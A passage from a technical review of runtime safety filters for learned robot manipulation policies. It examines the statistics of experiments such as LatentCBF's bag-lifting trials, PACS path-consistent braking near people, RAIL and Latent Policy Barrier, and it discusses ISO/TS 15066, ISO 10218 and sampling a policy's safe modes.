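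A filter can also look better or worse depending on what is counted. *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026) describes a real robot hand that had to turn objects to 4,800 target poses in total. For one of the policies, the filter lowered the share of targets reached from 95.2% to 91.5% at the looser tolerance. But the hand also reached more targets before it dropped the object, so whether the filter was worth using depends on how serious a drop is.

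### Interventions and the unfiltered baseline

Two filters with the same outcomes can differ greatly in how often and how much they change the policy's actions. The intervention rate is the share of control steps at which the filter changes the action, and the size of an intervention is the distance between the proposed and executed actions. A report should give both and say whether the average size includes unchanged steps. A filter that changes 30% of steps by 0.2 and one that changes 10% by 0.6 have the same average over all steps, but a policy may work with the first and not with the second.

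The intervention rate alone does not show whether the interventions were necessary. To determine that, the experimenter has to know what would have happened without them. Mootz and colleagues had this information when they counted refused actions that were in fact safe. On hardware, the nearest substitute is to run the unfiltered policy from the same starting arrangements.

Matched pairs make this baseline more informative. In *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (2026), a filter that predicts outcomes with an exact simulator raised the share of safe episodes for π0.5 on one benchmark from 65.7% to 91.4%. Among the 210 matched pairs, the filter made 55 episodes safe and one unsafe. McNemar's test uses only the 56 pairs whose outcomes differ. If changes in either direction were equally likely, the probability of so uneven a split would be negligible.

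Before the experiments, Agarwal decided to call two success rates equivalent only if the 90% confidence interval of their difference lay entirely between −3 and +3 percentage points. Around moving objects, π0.5 completed 62.9% of episodes without the filter and 61.4% with it. The difference was not statistically significant, but the interval was too wide to establish equivalence, so the filter may still reduce task success. Because episodes in the same scene tend to turn out alike, Agarwal averaged the results within each scene and treated each scene as one sample.

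### The bag results

Nakamura and colleagues ran 20 trials with each filter from each of the three starting arrangements described in the first section. Each cell below gives the percentages of spills, stalls and successes, in that order.

| Filter | Consistently unsafe start | Consistently safe start | Mixed start | All 60 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 100 | 85 / 0 / 15 | 62 / 0 / 38 |
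| Switching | 0 / 90 / 10 | 0 / 0 / 100 | 0 / 95 / 5 | 0 / 62 / 38 |
| Optimisation, classifier margin | 0 / 100 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 100 | 0 / 85 / 15 | 0 / 62 / 38 |
| Optimisation, smooth margin | 0 / 0 / 100 | 0 / 0 / 100 | 0 / 60 / 40 | 0 / 20 / 80 |

The switching filter used the critic trained on the smooth margin, so the second and fourth rows differ only in the type of filter, and the third and fourth differ only in the margin. The unfiltered policy, the switching filter and the optimisation-based filter with the classifier margin each succeeded in 23 of 60 trials. These two filters improved safety by replacing 37 spills with 37 stalls, but they did not lift any more bags. LatentCBF, the optimisation-based filter with the smooth margin, lifted 48 bags, so raising the success rate required both the optimisation-based filter and the smooth margin.

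The abstract of the published version describes this as doubling the success rate over switching, but the factor of two depends on weighting the three starts equally. Suppose a robot in service meets the consistently safe start in 90% of its jobs and each of the others in 5%. It would then succeed about 91% of the time with no filter or with the switching filter, and 97% of the time with LatentCBF. Without a filter, it would also spill the sweets in about 9% of jobs. All the filters prevent these spills, so most of the benefit here would come from having any filter at all.

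### Start by start

Nakamura and colleagues claim that LatentCBF removes the policy's unsafe modes without hindering the task. The evidence is strongest at the consistently unsafe start. From there, the arm lifted the bag safely in all 20 trials with LatentCBF, compared with two with the switching filter and none without a filter. Such a gap would almost never arise by chance. LatentCBF had 25 more successes than the switching filter overall, and 18 of them came from this start.

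From the consistently safe start, the policy succeeded in all 20 trials with each filter. This is good evidence against severe interference, but a filter that caused one trial in ten to fail could still plausibly produce the same result.

The mixed start is the most relevant one for a policy with several modes, and the results there do not support the claim well. LatentCBF stopped the spills, which had occurred in 17 of 20 unfiltered trials, but 12 of its 20 trials stalled. It succeeded eight times, compared with three for the unfiltered policy. If the filter had no effect on success, the probability of a difference at least this large would be 0.155 (two-sided Fisher's exact test), so the trials do not establish that LatentCBF completes more tasks from this start than the unfiltered policy does. The 95% confidence intervals for the success rates are wide, at 19% to 64% with LatentCBF and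 3% to 38% without it. If the true rates were 40% and 15%, an 80% chance of detecting the difference would require about 57 trials with the filter and 57 without it.

The comparison with switching at the mixed start is somewhat clearer, with eight successes against one (p = 0.02). The comparison with the classifier margin, which also had three successes, again gives p = 0.155.

LatentCBF's success rate was 100% from the consistently unsafe start but only 40% from the mixed one, which is odd because a policy that sometimes chooses the open end by itself should be easier to steer. Nakamura and colleagues say that the filter occasionally drove the policy into out-of-distribution states, but they do not say how many of the 12 stalls this explains. The cause may be that sliding the bag sideways from the consistently unsafe start happens to bring the arm to a position from which the demonstrations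 continue with a safe grasp, while sliding it from the mixed start does not. If so, the success rate from a fourth start could lie anywhere between the two.

The filter also does not remove any mode from the policy. It leaves the network's weights unchanged, so the policy may propose the closed-end lift again whenever it sees a similar image. The trials show that the arm carried out a safe lift instead. To tell whether the policy had switched modes, one would need to record which end of the bag it proposed to grasp after each intervention, or at least which end the arm held when the trial finished.

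### How much zero spills can show

If every trial has the same independent probability $p$ of a spill, the chance of seeing none in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. The largest rate that would still produce such a run 5% of the time is

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n},$$

or roughly $3/n$ when $n$ is large. For 60 trials this is 4.9%. However, the unfiltered policy never spilled from the consistently safe start, so those 20 trials hardly test a filter's ability to prevent spills. The other 40 leave room for a rate of 7.2%, and the 20 trials from any single start leave room for 14%. Showing at the same confidence that the spill rate is below 1% takes 299 trials without a spill.

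These figures assume independent trials. Twenty trials from one arrangement of arm and bag share the same camera view, the same grasp position and probably the same errors in the critic. A standard correction divides the number of trials by $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of trials per start and $\rho$ is the correlation between two trials from the same start. The table applies this to 60 trials without a spill, arranged in two ways:

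| Correlation $\rho$ | Limit with 3 starts, 20 trials each | Limit with 30 starts, 2 trials each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| 0.1 | 13% | 5.3% |
| 0.5 | 41% | 7.2% |
| 1 | 63% | 9.5% |

The filtered policy had no spills, so its $\rho$ cannot be estimated. For the unfiltered policy, the published percentages imply a $\rho$ of about 0.87, which is high partly because the team picked starts that differed. Spreading the same 60 trials over 30 starts would have given much more information about how the filter behaves in general, and two trials per start would still give some sign of whether the policy mixes modes there.

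Even the corrected limits apply only to starting conditions drawn at random from those the robot will meet, and Nakamura and colleagues chose theirs by hand. They also deliberately included unsafe grasps in the demonstrations. This was a sensible way to produce enough failures for a test, since a policy that spills once in 200 trials would need thousands of runs to show an improvement. But it means the 62% spill rate does not describe diffusion policies in general, and the 80% success rate does not predict results for a policy without deliberately added faults.

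The filter's training data also included runs of the diffusion policy it was tested with. Its world model learned from 735 recordings of that policy, random actions and exploratory remote control, and half of the critic's training runs used the policy too. The block-pulling experiments with UNISafe showed that a latent filter can do worse than no filter when the base policy differs from the one used to collect its training data. The bag trials don't test LatentCBF under that condition.

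The paper reports the size of the corrections for the simulated car but neither their size nor their frequency for the bag trials, so it does not show whether smaller interventions explain the higher success rate on the arm. It also compares LatentCBF with the switching filter at only one threshold, 0.05, and with only one rule for returning control to the policy. A switching filter that let go of the bag before returning control might have stalled less often.

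### A lift without a policy

Nakamura and colleagues also tested the filters without the policy, using the fixed diagonal lift described earlier. They show ten hand trajectories for each method, with $\alpha$ set to 0.85 or 0.925 for the optimisation-based filters. Without a filter, every lift spilled the sweets. The switching filter kept the bag lowest and almost in place, while LatentCBF suppressed the upward part of the motion and let the arm slide the bag sideways.

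The playback test used fixed commands, so the difference in movement must come from the filters. But in the trials with the diffusion policy, each correction changes the next image and therefore the next proposal. The playback test cannot show task completion, because the robot slides a bag along the table without lifting it.

The previous section gave a 20% spill rate in this test for a critic trained without the task policy's actions. If the ten plotted trajectories are all the trials, that is two spills, which would not differ clearly even from no spills in ten trials ($p = 0.47$). The erratic hand movements are better evidence that this critic had misjudged the actions.

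### Other comparisons from 2026

No one seems to have independently repeated the bag trials yet. Knoedler, Liu and colleagues (2026) use a similar method in *Sim2CBF*. They criticise LatentCBF's search method for scaling poorly to actions with many dimensions, and instead interpolate between a few sampled actions, which requires fewer samples. Their filter computes its barrier function by simulating a backup policy, so it needs no retraining when the model or failure set changes. But their hardware task is to keep a box from toppling, so it does not retest the result with the bag.

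On a physical arm, Agarwal ran 16 episodes of π0.5 with a barrier filter and 16 without it. The arm touched the hazard in 3 filtered episodes and 11 unfiltered ones, and it completed the placement in 11 filtered episodes and 13 unfiltered ones. Agarwal did not test a switching filter. Seo and Bajcsy tested filters over both a diffusion policy and π0.5 on hardware, with 20 trials each, but they compared an ordinary critic with one trained on worst-case outcomes. In *Certify, Then Select* (2026), a filter limited the effort of every chunk from a frozen diffusion policy, and the robot hand stalled with the can still in its grip, so a robot can still stall when a filter corrects its actions.

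The most direct comparison comes from a simulated recycling task. Cao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling*, used the token-based policy OpenVLA to carry a conductive object past the two terminals of a battery. Coming within 20 mm of both terminals at once counts as a hazard, because the object could then cause a short circuit. The filter looks three control steps ahead, and the team varied what it does after rejecting an action. It can hold the arm still, retreat from the terminals, search a fixed list of alternatives for one close to the proposal, or calculate a small correction with a barrier constraint. Each version ran on 192 matched episodes. With a filter that rejects an action only when it would bring the object near both terminals, the results were:

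| Response to a rejected action | Task success | Hazard | Steps with an intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 44.8% | 26.9% | – |
| Hold still | 14.6% | 3.6% | 20.6% |
| Retreat | 42.7% | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| Search near the proposal | 50.0% | 21.9% | 3.5% |
| Barrier correction | 46.9% | 14.1% | 1.7% |

Here, switching to a retreat led to significantly fewer hazards than the small correction, but the difference in task success was not statistically significant. Holding still reduced successes by about two thirds and intervened ten times as often as the retreat. This is probably because the policy keeps proposing the blocked movement, a loop that causes many stalls.

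The task success column includes successes with a hazard, so we can only bound the share of safe successes. That share is at least 41.1% for the retreat, since at most 1.6% of episodes can be both successful and hazardous. It could be from 32.8% to 46.9% for the barrier correction. The correction might therefore have produced more safe successes than the retreat, even though it left far more hazards.

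Cao and colleagues attribute the remaining hazards to corrections that stay close to the original command. A small correction lets the arm continue along the edge of the forbidden region, which is itself risky when the hazard is defined by distance. In the bag trials, sweets that slide to the mouth of the bag and stay there do not count as a spill, so moving along the edge does not worsen the results.

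The choice of safety distance may also have favoured the retreat. In a second version, the filter kept the object 10 mm from each terminal, but the hazard measure still used 20 mm. A correction that stopped 12 mm from both terminals would therefore satisfy the filter and still count as a hazard. The team tuned the distances only with the retreat, then reused them for the other responses. In those tests, with both rules set to 5 mm, hazards remained in 31.2% of episodes under the first rule and 8.0% under the second. With a suitable distance for each rule, both figures fell to 1.6%. A wider distance might also have closed some of the gap for the barrier correction.

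Retreating also worked better with a second version of OpenVLA, which moved a bowl. Both small corrections left task success and hazards the same as with no filter. These tests were all in simulation, with exact positions for the object and the terminals. On hardware near a moving person, Römer and colleagues also found that a barrier-function correction did worse than another filter, which keeps the robot on the policy's own path.

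## Filtering whole action chunks without leading the policy into unfamiliar states

A safe correction can still ruin the task, because it may move the robot into a state where the base policy has no training data. People usually record demonstrations without a safety filter running, so the recordings don't show how to carry on after a filter has pushed the arm aside. PACS (path-consistent safety filtering), the method that beat a barrier function near a moving person, tries to avoid this problem by changing only how fast the robot moves along the policy's planned path.

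### A push to the side

In one task that Römer and colleagues used to test PACS, an arm puts red blocks into a box while a person takes green blocks from the same table. Suppose the gripper is on its way to a red block when the person's hand, 10 cm away, moves towards it from the side at 40 cm/s. A barrier function with a gain of 2 per second lets a 10 cm gap close at no more than 20 cm/s, so the gripper has to back away at 20 cm/s at first, and faster as the gap shrinks. After half a second, the gap is still almost 4 cm, but the gripper has moved about 14 cm to the side.

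The person then picks up a green block and withdraws. The filter stops intervening and the policy regains control, but its wrist camera now shows the table from an angle that may not appear in any of its 50 demonstrations, so its next chunk is unreliable. That chunk may move the arm further from the red block, and the following chunk would then start from an even less familiar view.

On the real arm, Römer and colleagues plotted the gripper's paths over the area that the demonstrations covered. The barrier function often pushed the gripper out of this area, and the policy had difficulty bringing it back. When the policy did recover, it usually took a few seconds.

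### Braking along the path

PACS starts from the whole action chunk. Each action is a small change in the joint angles, so PACS adds the changes to the arm's current position to get a series of waypoints $\hat q_0, \ldots, \hat q_h$. On the real arm, the diffusion policy outputs 16 actions at a time, and the robot executes six of them before the policy samples again.

A planner then turns the waypoints into a timed trajectory. It looks for the fastest motion that passes through all of them within the arm's limits:

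$$\min\ t_h \quad \text{subject to}\quad q(t_k) = \hat q_k \ \text{ for } k = 0, \ldots, h,$$

with further limits on joint angle, speed, acceleration and jerk (how quickly the acceleration changes). This takes about 5 milliseconds per chunk.

While the arm moves, a safety loop runs 1,000 times a second. It takes the next short piece of the trajectory and appends a stopping manoeuvre, which brakes the arm along the same path. For every moment of this combined motion, it computes the space $C_{\text{robot}}(t)$ that the arm could occupy and the space $C_{\text{object}}(t)$ that the person could have reached by then. The motion passes if, at every moment,

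$$C_{\text{robot}}(t) \cap C_{\text{object}}(t) = \emptyset \quad\text{or}\quad T_{\text{robot}}(t) \le T_{\text{safe}},$$

where $T_{\text{robot}}$ is the arm's kinetic energy and $T_{\text{safe}}$ is the most energy it may have if it could touch the person. If contact is forbidden, $T_{\text{safe}}$ is zero and the arm must be at rest before the two spaces overlap.

If the motion passes, the arm executes the short piece. If it fails, the arm carries out the stopping manoeuvre from the last check that passed. The arm therefore always has a stopping manoeuvre that the software has already checked. When the person moves away, the checks pass again and the arm speeds up along its path.

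By a rough calculation, the arm must start braking while the person's hand is still about 36 cm away. Suppose one joint is turning at 1.25 radians per second and brakes within the acceleration and jerk limits that Römer and colleagues set for the real arm. It takes 0.15 seconds to stop, and a gripper 60 cm from the joint travels almost 6 cm in that time. A hand moving at up to 2 m/s could cover another 30 cm. The arm must brake even earlier if the software allows for measurement errors and delay.

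### What the policy sees after a stop

Stopping the arm on its path could still put the policy in an unfamiliar state if the policy received the arm's speed as an input, because hardly any demonstrations include a standstill halfway to a block. Römer and colleagues therefore give the policies on the real arm only joint angles and camera images, so that a stationary arm looks much like one passing through the same position.

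In simulation, the separation is less strict because the policy receives the gripper's two most recent positions, which are identical when the gripper has stopped. Task success still hardly changed, which suggests that a policy can tolerate some information about speed, at least if the stops are short.

Staying on the path doesn't help when a task depends on speed. If an arm brakes halfway through tossing a tomato into a bin, the tomato will land short.

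### Why the filter plans the whole chunk

Earlier path-consistent filters for learned policies accept one goal position at a time and plan for the arm to stop there. Given a chunk of actions, such a filter must either stop the arm at every waypoint, which is very slow, or skip some waypoints, which changes the motion. PACS plans through all the waypoints at once, so the arm can pass each one without stopping.

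Römer and colleagues also tested the planner in runs that needed no filter, with no person at the table and the blocks always in the same starting positions. The sorting policy succeeded in 93% of runs both with the planner and with the usual method of sending actions to the arm at a fixed rate, but the planner shortened the average run from 25.2 to 21.7 seconds.

### What the guarantee assumes

The safety proof holds only under certain conditions. The system must locate the person with limited error and delay, and the person must not exceed the speed and acceleration assumed in the software. The arm must start from a safe position and follow its planned trajectory to within a known error. If the cameras miss a hand altogether, the proof doesn't apply.

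The proof also covers only contact with objects the system tracks. It doesn't cover what happens to anything the robot is holding, so an arm could stop in time to avoid hitting a person's hand and still spill the sweets. An arm at rest counts as safe, so the proof doesn't rule out a person bumping into it.

### Three simulated tasks

Römer and colleagues simulated three standard tasks: lifting a block, putting a can in a bin and fitting a square nut onto a peg. They added a ball that moves around the tabletop in fixed patterns. The table gives the share of 100 runs in which the robot completed the task.

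| Method | Block | Can | Nut | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety layer, direct control of the gripper | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| PACS planning with the filter off | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.70 |
| Control barrier function | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| Single actions, no contact allowed | 0.97 | 0.26 | 0.00 | 0.41 |
| Single actions, gentle contact allowed | 0.94 | 0.33 | 0.04 | 0.44 |
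| PACS, no contact allowed | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| PACS, gentle contact allowed | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.38 | 0.72 |

The drop from 0.91 to about 0.70 occurs even with the filter off. Römer and colleagues attribute it mostly to small errors in converting gripper positions into joint angles, which matter most when fitting the nut. The first row also used eight actions per chunk instead of two, which may have contributed. Braking made no clear difference, since 0.69 and 0.72 are both close enough to 0.70 for chance to explain the gaps.

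According to the abstract, PACS outperforms barrier functions by up to 68%. This figure is in percentage points. PACS completed 72% of runs (216 of 300) and barrier functions completed 4% (11 of 300), so PACS completed almost 20 times as many. The paper's 28% gain from planning whole chunks is also in percentage points. It comes almost entirely from the can and nut tasks, because lifting a block worked about as well with single actions.

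### Beside a person

In the hardware tests, a Franka arm had to sort blocks, take blocks from a person's moving hand, and bring a fork with food to a mouth. The measured feeding trials used a printed face with a hole for the mouth, and a real person took part only in a demonstration. The team also tested the handover with SmolVLA, a small vision-language-action model that uses flow matching. Each figure comes from 30 runs.

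| Task and policy | Success without filter | Success with PACS | Time in violation without filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting, diffusion | 77% | 80% | 67% |
| Handover, diffusion | 100% | 97% | 32% |
| Handover, SmolVLA | 77% | 80% | 41% |
| Feeding, diffusion | 63% | 63% | 85% |

With PACS, the team recorded no violations. Without it, every run contained at least one, so no run was both successful and safe.

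A violation here means that the arm could have reached the person with too much energy, given how fast people can move, not that it hit anyone. The measure uses the same model of robot and person as the filter, so zero violations mainly shows that the filter worked as designed. It doesn't independently test whether the model's bounds were right.

Römer and colleagues had predicted that task success would stay within five percentage points of the unfiltered policy, and it did. Across all four rows, the policies completed 95 of 120 runs without the filter and 96 with it. But with so few runs, the 95% confidence interval for the difference extends about ten points either way, so the filter could still lower success by more than five points.

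### The limits on contact

In the sorting task, the arm has to be at rest whenever it could touch the person. In the handover, it may have up to 0.265 joules of kinetic energy if the hand is free to move away and 0.014 joules if the hand could get trapped. In the feeding task, where the fork could hit an eye, the limit is 0.001 joules. For an arm with an effective moving mass of 3 kg, these three energy limits correspond to speeds of about 42, 10 and 2.6 cm/s.

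These two kinds of rule follow ISO/TS 15066, a specification for industrial robots that work near people. Speed and separation monitoring forbids contact while the robot is moving, and power and force limiting allows contact that is gentle enough. The joule values come from earlier work by some of the same researchers.

ISO/TS 15066 is still in force but is being phased out. ISO (2016) lists it as published, last confirmed in 2022 and now due for revision. The Serbian standards institute's catalogue entry, ISS's *ISO/TS 15066:2016* (2016), dates that status to June 2025 and marks the project meant to replace the specification as abandoned. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, written by a member of the ISO robotics committee, explains that the content has moved into the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2. That edition is therefore the place to start when designing a new installation.

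*Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026) added both parts of the new edition of ISO 10218 to the European Commission's list of recognised standards on 7 September 2026. Machines that follow them now count as meeting the corresponding requirements of the EU's Machinery Directive, unless someone shows otherwise. The list lapses on 20 January 2027, when a new regulation replaces the directive.

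Meeting the joule limits would not be enough to comply with the standard. According to IBF Solutions, the standard limits force and pressure, and distinguishes between a trapped body part and one that can move away. A builder would have to show that a given energy keeps both force and pressure below their limits, and a sharp fork can exceed a pressure limit with very little energy. The standard's default reliability level for a protective stop is performance level d, the second-highest of five. Römer and colleagues report no such rating for their research software.

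The feeding robot would probably fall outside ISO 10218-2, which excludes healthcare, aids for people with physical impairments and consumer products (ISO, 2025). A home robot that picks up bags of sweets would be excluded too.

### Was the barrier function a fair opponent?

On the sorting task with a person, the policy succeeded in 43% of runs with the barrier function and in 80% with PACS. If each figure comes from 30 runs, a gap this large would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred ($p = 0.007$). So PACS beat this barrier function, but it is less clear how far the result applies to barrier functions in general.

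The baseline is a 2022 method designed for food preparation, and the paper reports no tuning for the new tasks. Römer and colleagues cite a 2025 barrier-function method that aims to keep the arm on its task, but they did not test it. The baseline's success rate averaged 4% in simulation and was zero on two of the three tasks, which suggests that occasional unfamiliar states were not the only problem. Agarwal's barrier filter over π0.5, described in the previous section, hardly changed task success around moving objects. The policy and tasks were different, but the result shows that a barrier function does not have to ruin task performance.

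The two filters may also have been solving different problems. PACS may let a hand come right up to the arm as long as the arm is at rest. A barrier function on distance has to keep them apart, so the arm must retreat when the hand advances. The safety rule doesn't require this retreat, which is what takes the policy into unfamiliar states. A better baseline would allow the arm to stand still near the person.

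### Why waiting works here but not with the bag

Optimisation beat switching by 80% to 38% in the bag-of-sweets task, but here a filter that simply stops did better than one that corrects the motion. The most likely explanation is that the person's hand soon moves away while the robot waits, so the dangerous chunk becomes safe without being changed. Waiting does not help when the gripper is holding the closed end of the bag, because lifting it will still spill the sweets. The battery-recycling experiment fits this explanation, since the terminals do not move either, and holding still did badly there.

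Where a correction takes the robot also matters. Sliding the bag sideways may have helped the policy find a safe grasp, whereas pushing the arm away from a hand moved it outside the area that the demonstrations covered.

This explanation is an inference from experiments that used different robots, policies and filters. One could test it by having the person in the sorting task leave a hand resting beside the last red block. PACS should then wait until time runs out, while a filter that can go around the hand might still finish. Römer and colleagues designed PACS for moving obstacles and leave stationary ones to future work.

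### Stopping in front of a fixed obstacle

An earlier method, *RAIL* (Jung, Anthony and colleagues, 2024), does stop for stationary obstacles. It checks the part of each chunk that the robot is about to execute, and whether the robot could still stop safely afterwards. For the first check, it computes the whole volume that the arm sweeps through, since an arm can be clear of a glass at two consecutive waypoints and hit it in between. If either check fails, the robot follows the stopping plan it stored earlier. Once it has stopped, the policy proposes a new chunk.

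Waiting can succeed even if the obstacle doesn't move, because a diffusion policy samples at random and waiting gives it more attempts. In one simulated run, the arm had to reach through a narrow gap to pick up a can. The policy proposed one unsafe chunk after another until it happened to sample a path that passed the check.

In this pick-and-place task, the share of runs that were both safe and successful rose from 58% to 68% for the diffusion policy, but the extra attempts lengthened the average run from 723 to 1,385 steps. Jung and colleagues also tested ACT, another policy that outputs chunks, and its share of safe, successful runs fell from 62% to 58%. Users normally run ACT without random sampling, so it tends to repeat the same proposal after a stop, which may partly explain the drop.

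The filter worked better with shorter chunks. Jung and colleagues compared eight versions of each policy. When the robot executed eight actions before sampling again, the filter raised the diffusion policy's safe success rate by 9 percentage points on average, and every version improved. With 16 actions, the average gain was 2 points, and at least one version lost 14. For ACT, the filter produced a gain of 2 points with eight actions and a loss of 7 with 16. A longer chunk has more chances to include a collision, and the filter rejects the whole chunk if it predicts even one.

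In two simpler maze tasks, the diffusion policy always reached the goal, but it did so without touching a wall or breaking the speed limit in only 15% of runs. With RAIL, 97% and 95% of runs were safe and successful. The safe planner that supplies the stops managed only 58% and 49% by itself because it can't plan far ahead. However, the maze policy had learned from data that included collisions, so there was a lot of room to improve its safety.

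RAIL checks the next chunk while the robot is still executing the current one, so it has to predict what the policy will observe when the current chunk ends. This is manageable when the observations are positions of known objects, but much harder when they are camera images. RAIL would also be a poor choice for a robot working next to a person, because it assumes that obstacles don't move and a plan took 0.42 seconds on the real arm, compared with 0.2 milliseconds for one of PACS's checks.

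### Steering back towards the demonstrations

Instead of avoiding unfamiliar states, a system can help the policy to return from them. Sun and Song (2025), in *Latent Policy Barrier*, compress every image from the demonstrations into a latent. During a run, they compare the latent $z$ of the current image with the nearest one from the demonstrations, $z^{\text{NN}}$:

$$\delta(z) = \lVert z - z^{\text{NN}} \rVert^2.$$

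If this distance is small, the robot executes the policy's chunk as it is. If it exceeds a threshold, the method changes how the policy generates the chunk. A learned dynamics model predicts the latent that the noisy chunk $\mathbf{A}^k$ would lead to, and the method adjusts the network's noise estimate so that this prediction moves closer to a demonstration:

$$\hat\varepsilon = \varepsilon_\theta(\mathbf{A}^k) + \eta\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_k}\ \nabla_{\mathbf{A}^k}\,\delta\big(d_\phi(z, \mathbf{A}^k)\big).$$

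Here $d_\phi$ is the dynamics model, $\eta$ sets the strength of the steering, and the square root weakens the steering as the noise in the chunk decreases. Sun and Song print a minus sign in front of $\eta$, but the policy subtracts the noise estimate, so a minus sign would increase the distance. They steer only in the last rounds, for example the last 10 of 100, because before then the chunk is too noisy for the prediction to be useful.

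The dynamics model has to predict what happens in situations the demonstrations don't cover, so its training data needs to include mistakes. In simulation, Sun and Song collect these by running partially trained versions of the policy and recording the results, whether or not the task succeeds. Nobody has to label the recordings or correct the robot.

With a fifth of the usual demonstrations, the method raised success from 68% to 85% when two arms passed a hammer between them, and from 27% to 39% when hanging up a tool. Retraining the policy on its own successful runs gave 79% and 29%. When a real arm had to fit a belt over two pulleys, successes rose from 22 to 30 out of 40, a difference that would arise by chance about one time in ten. In another test, neither the cup nor the saucer was in the wrist camera's view at the start. The unaided policy moved the arm further the wrong way until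 a joint reached its limit, while the steered policy tilted the camera down, found the objects and completed the task.

A method like this could run behind a filter that pushes the arm aside, but these experiments do not show how well that would work. Sun and Song disturbed the robot by adding random noise to its actions, and their method lost less performance than the alternatives. Random disturbances partly cancel out, whereas a filter keeps pushing the arm away from a hand in one direction for as long as the hand is there. Sun and Song also say the method corrects only small, short-term deviations.

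A filter that keeps the robot near the filter's own training data can still lead the policy into unfamiliar states. UNISafe avoids states that its world model cannot predict, but the world model and the diffusion policy learned from different recordings, so the model could predict states that are far from the policy's data. Ahmed and Begum's method reflects the policy's limits more closely, because its critic lowers the score of images that do not resemble the demonstrations.

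Despite its name, Latent Policy Barrier contains no safety constraint, and a familiar state can still be dangerous. A gripper lifting the bag of sweets by its closed end is close to that policy's training data, so the method would not correct the lift. If the arm were in a less familiar position, the method might even steer it towards such a lift.

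## Choosing a safe mode among the policy's own proposals

If the demonstrations include both a safe and a dangerous way of doing the task, a filter may be able to discard the policy's unsafe proposals and let the robot execute one of the others, instead of constructing a correction. Because the policy generated that motion, the robot is less likely to end up in the unfamiliar states described in the previous section.

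### Conditioning on safety

Let $\pi(a)$ be the probability density that the policy gives to a chunk $a$ for the current observation, and let $S$ be the set of safe chunks. The policy proposes a safe chunk with probability $p = \int_S \pi(a)\,da$. Conditioning on safety keeps the policy's distribution inside $S$, removes it elsewhere and rescales what is left:

$$q^*(a) = \begin{cases} \pi(a)/p & \text{if } a \in S, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

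The unsafe mode now has probability zero for this observation. If several safe modes remain, their relative odds stay the same. The network's weights do not change, so the filter has to repeat the operation for every new chunk.

Conditioning is also the smallest change that makes the policy safe, if one measures change by the Kullback-Leibler divergence $D(q\,\Vert\,\pi) = \int q \ln (q/\pi)$. This quantity is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as $q$ puts probability where $\pi$ has little. Take any distribution $q$ that lies entirely in $S$. Inside $S$, $\pi = p\,q^*$, so

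$$D(q\,\Vert\,\pi) = \int_S q \ln\frac{q}{p\,q^*} = D(q\,\Vert\,q^*) + \ln\frac{1}{p}.$$

The first term is never negative and is zero only when $q = q^*$, so no safe distribution is closer to the policy than $q^*$. The divergence of $q^*$ from the policy is $\ln(1/p)$, which is 0 if the policy is always safe, 1.2 if it is safe 30% of the time and 4.6 if it is safe 1% of the time. If $p$ is zero, the policy has no safe proposals to condition on, and the robot needs a fallback.

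### A forbidden interval between two modes

Suppose a vehicle has to steer around an obstacle. Its policy has two modes, one centred on a steering value of +0.2 with weight 0.7 and the other on −1.0 with weight 0.3, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. Every steering value between −0.5 and +0.6 leads to a collision, and the policy has just proposed +0.2.

A switching filter whose fallback is to brake stops the vehicle. An optimisation-based filter changes the steering to the nearest safe value, +0.6. This is only 0.4 from the proposal but eight standard deviations from the mode, where the density is about $10^{-14}$ of its peak, so the policy almost never steers like that. The vehicle also passes the obstacle with no margin. Conditioning leaves only the second mode, so the vehicle steers to about −1.0. This changes the steering by 1.2, three times as much as the optimisation-based filter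 does, but the policy steers to about −1.0 in 30% of cases anyway.

The two methods differ because there is a second mode. Without it, conditioning would leave only the far tail of the first mode, and the vehicle would steer to about +0.606 on average, almost the same as the nearest safe value.

Conditioning can also rely too heavily on a very small mode. If the policy gave −1.0 a weight of one in a million, conditioning would still choose it, because the tail beyond +0.6 has even less probability. A mode that small may be a training artefact that no demonstrator showed. The divergence would rise from 1.2 to 13.8, which serves as a warning.

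### Sampling until a proposal is safe

Conditioning a diffusion policy on safety does not require computing its density, which is hard. The system can draw chunks one after another and execute the first that passes the safety check. If the check is correct, that chunk is an exact sample from $q^*$. This takes $1/p$ draws on average, and the chance of finding at least one safe chunk in $N$ independent draws is $1-(1-p)^N$.

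| Probability $p$ of a safe chunk | Divergence $\ln(1/p)$ | Chance of success with 5 draws | Draws needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 97% | 5 |
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 83% | 9 |
| 0.1 | 2.3 | 41% | 29 |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 5% | 299 |

Drawing 299 chunks from π0 one after another would take almost 22 seconds, at the 73 milliseconds per chunk that Black and colleagues measured. Drawing them in parallel is faster. *Describe-Then-Act* (2026) encodes the camera images once, draws five chunks and uses a learned model to predict the outcome of each. If none passes, the system can draw more batches, up to a fixed limit, before it turns to a fallback. With $p = 0.3$, a second batch of five would raise the chance that at least one chunk passes from 83% to 97%. The limit also makes the robot very unlikely to find, and so act on, a one-in-a-million mode.

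Many systems use best-of-N selection, scoring all $N$ chunks and executing the best one. If the score measures safety, the best chunk may simply be the one that moves the arm least. Unlike conditioning on safety, this selection shifts the distribution even when every chunk is safe. The shift is $\ln N - (N-1)/N$ if no two scores are equal. For nine chunks that is 1.3, slightly more than the shift from conditioning when 70% of the proposals are unsafe.

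When a score combines safety with the task, good task performance can outweigh a safety risk. *SanD-Planner* (2026) draws several paths for a mobile robot from a diffusion policy and picks the one with the lowest weighted sum of three penalties, for closeness to obstacles, path length and distance from the goal. It calculates the obstacle penalty from a depth image, so it doesn't need a learned critic, which could fail in new surroundings. But it can still pick a path that passes too close to an obstacle if that path is short enough. A builder who wants to condition the policy on safety has to reject the unsafe paths first and compare only the rest.

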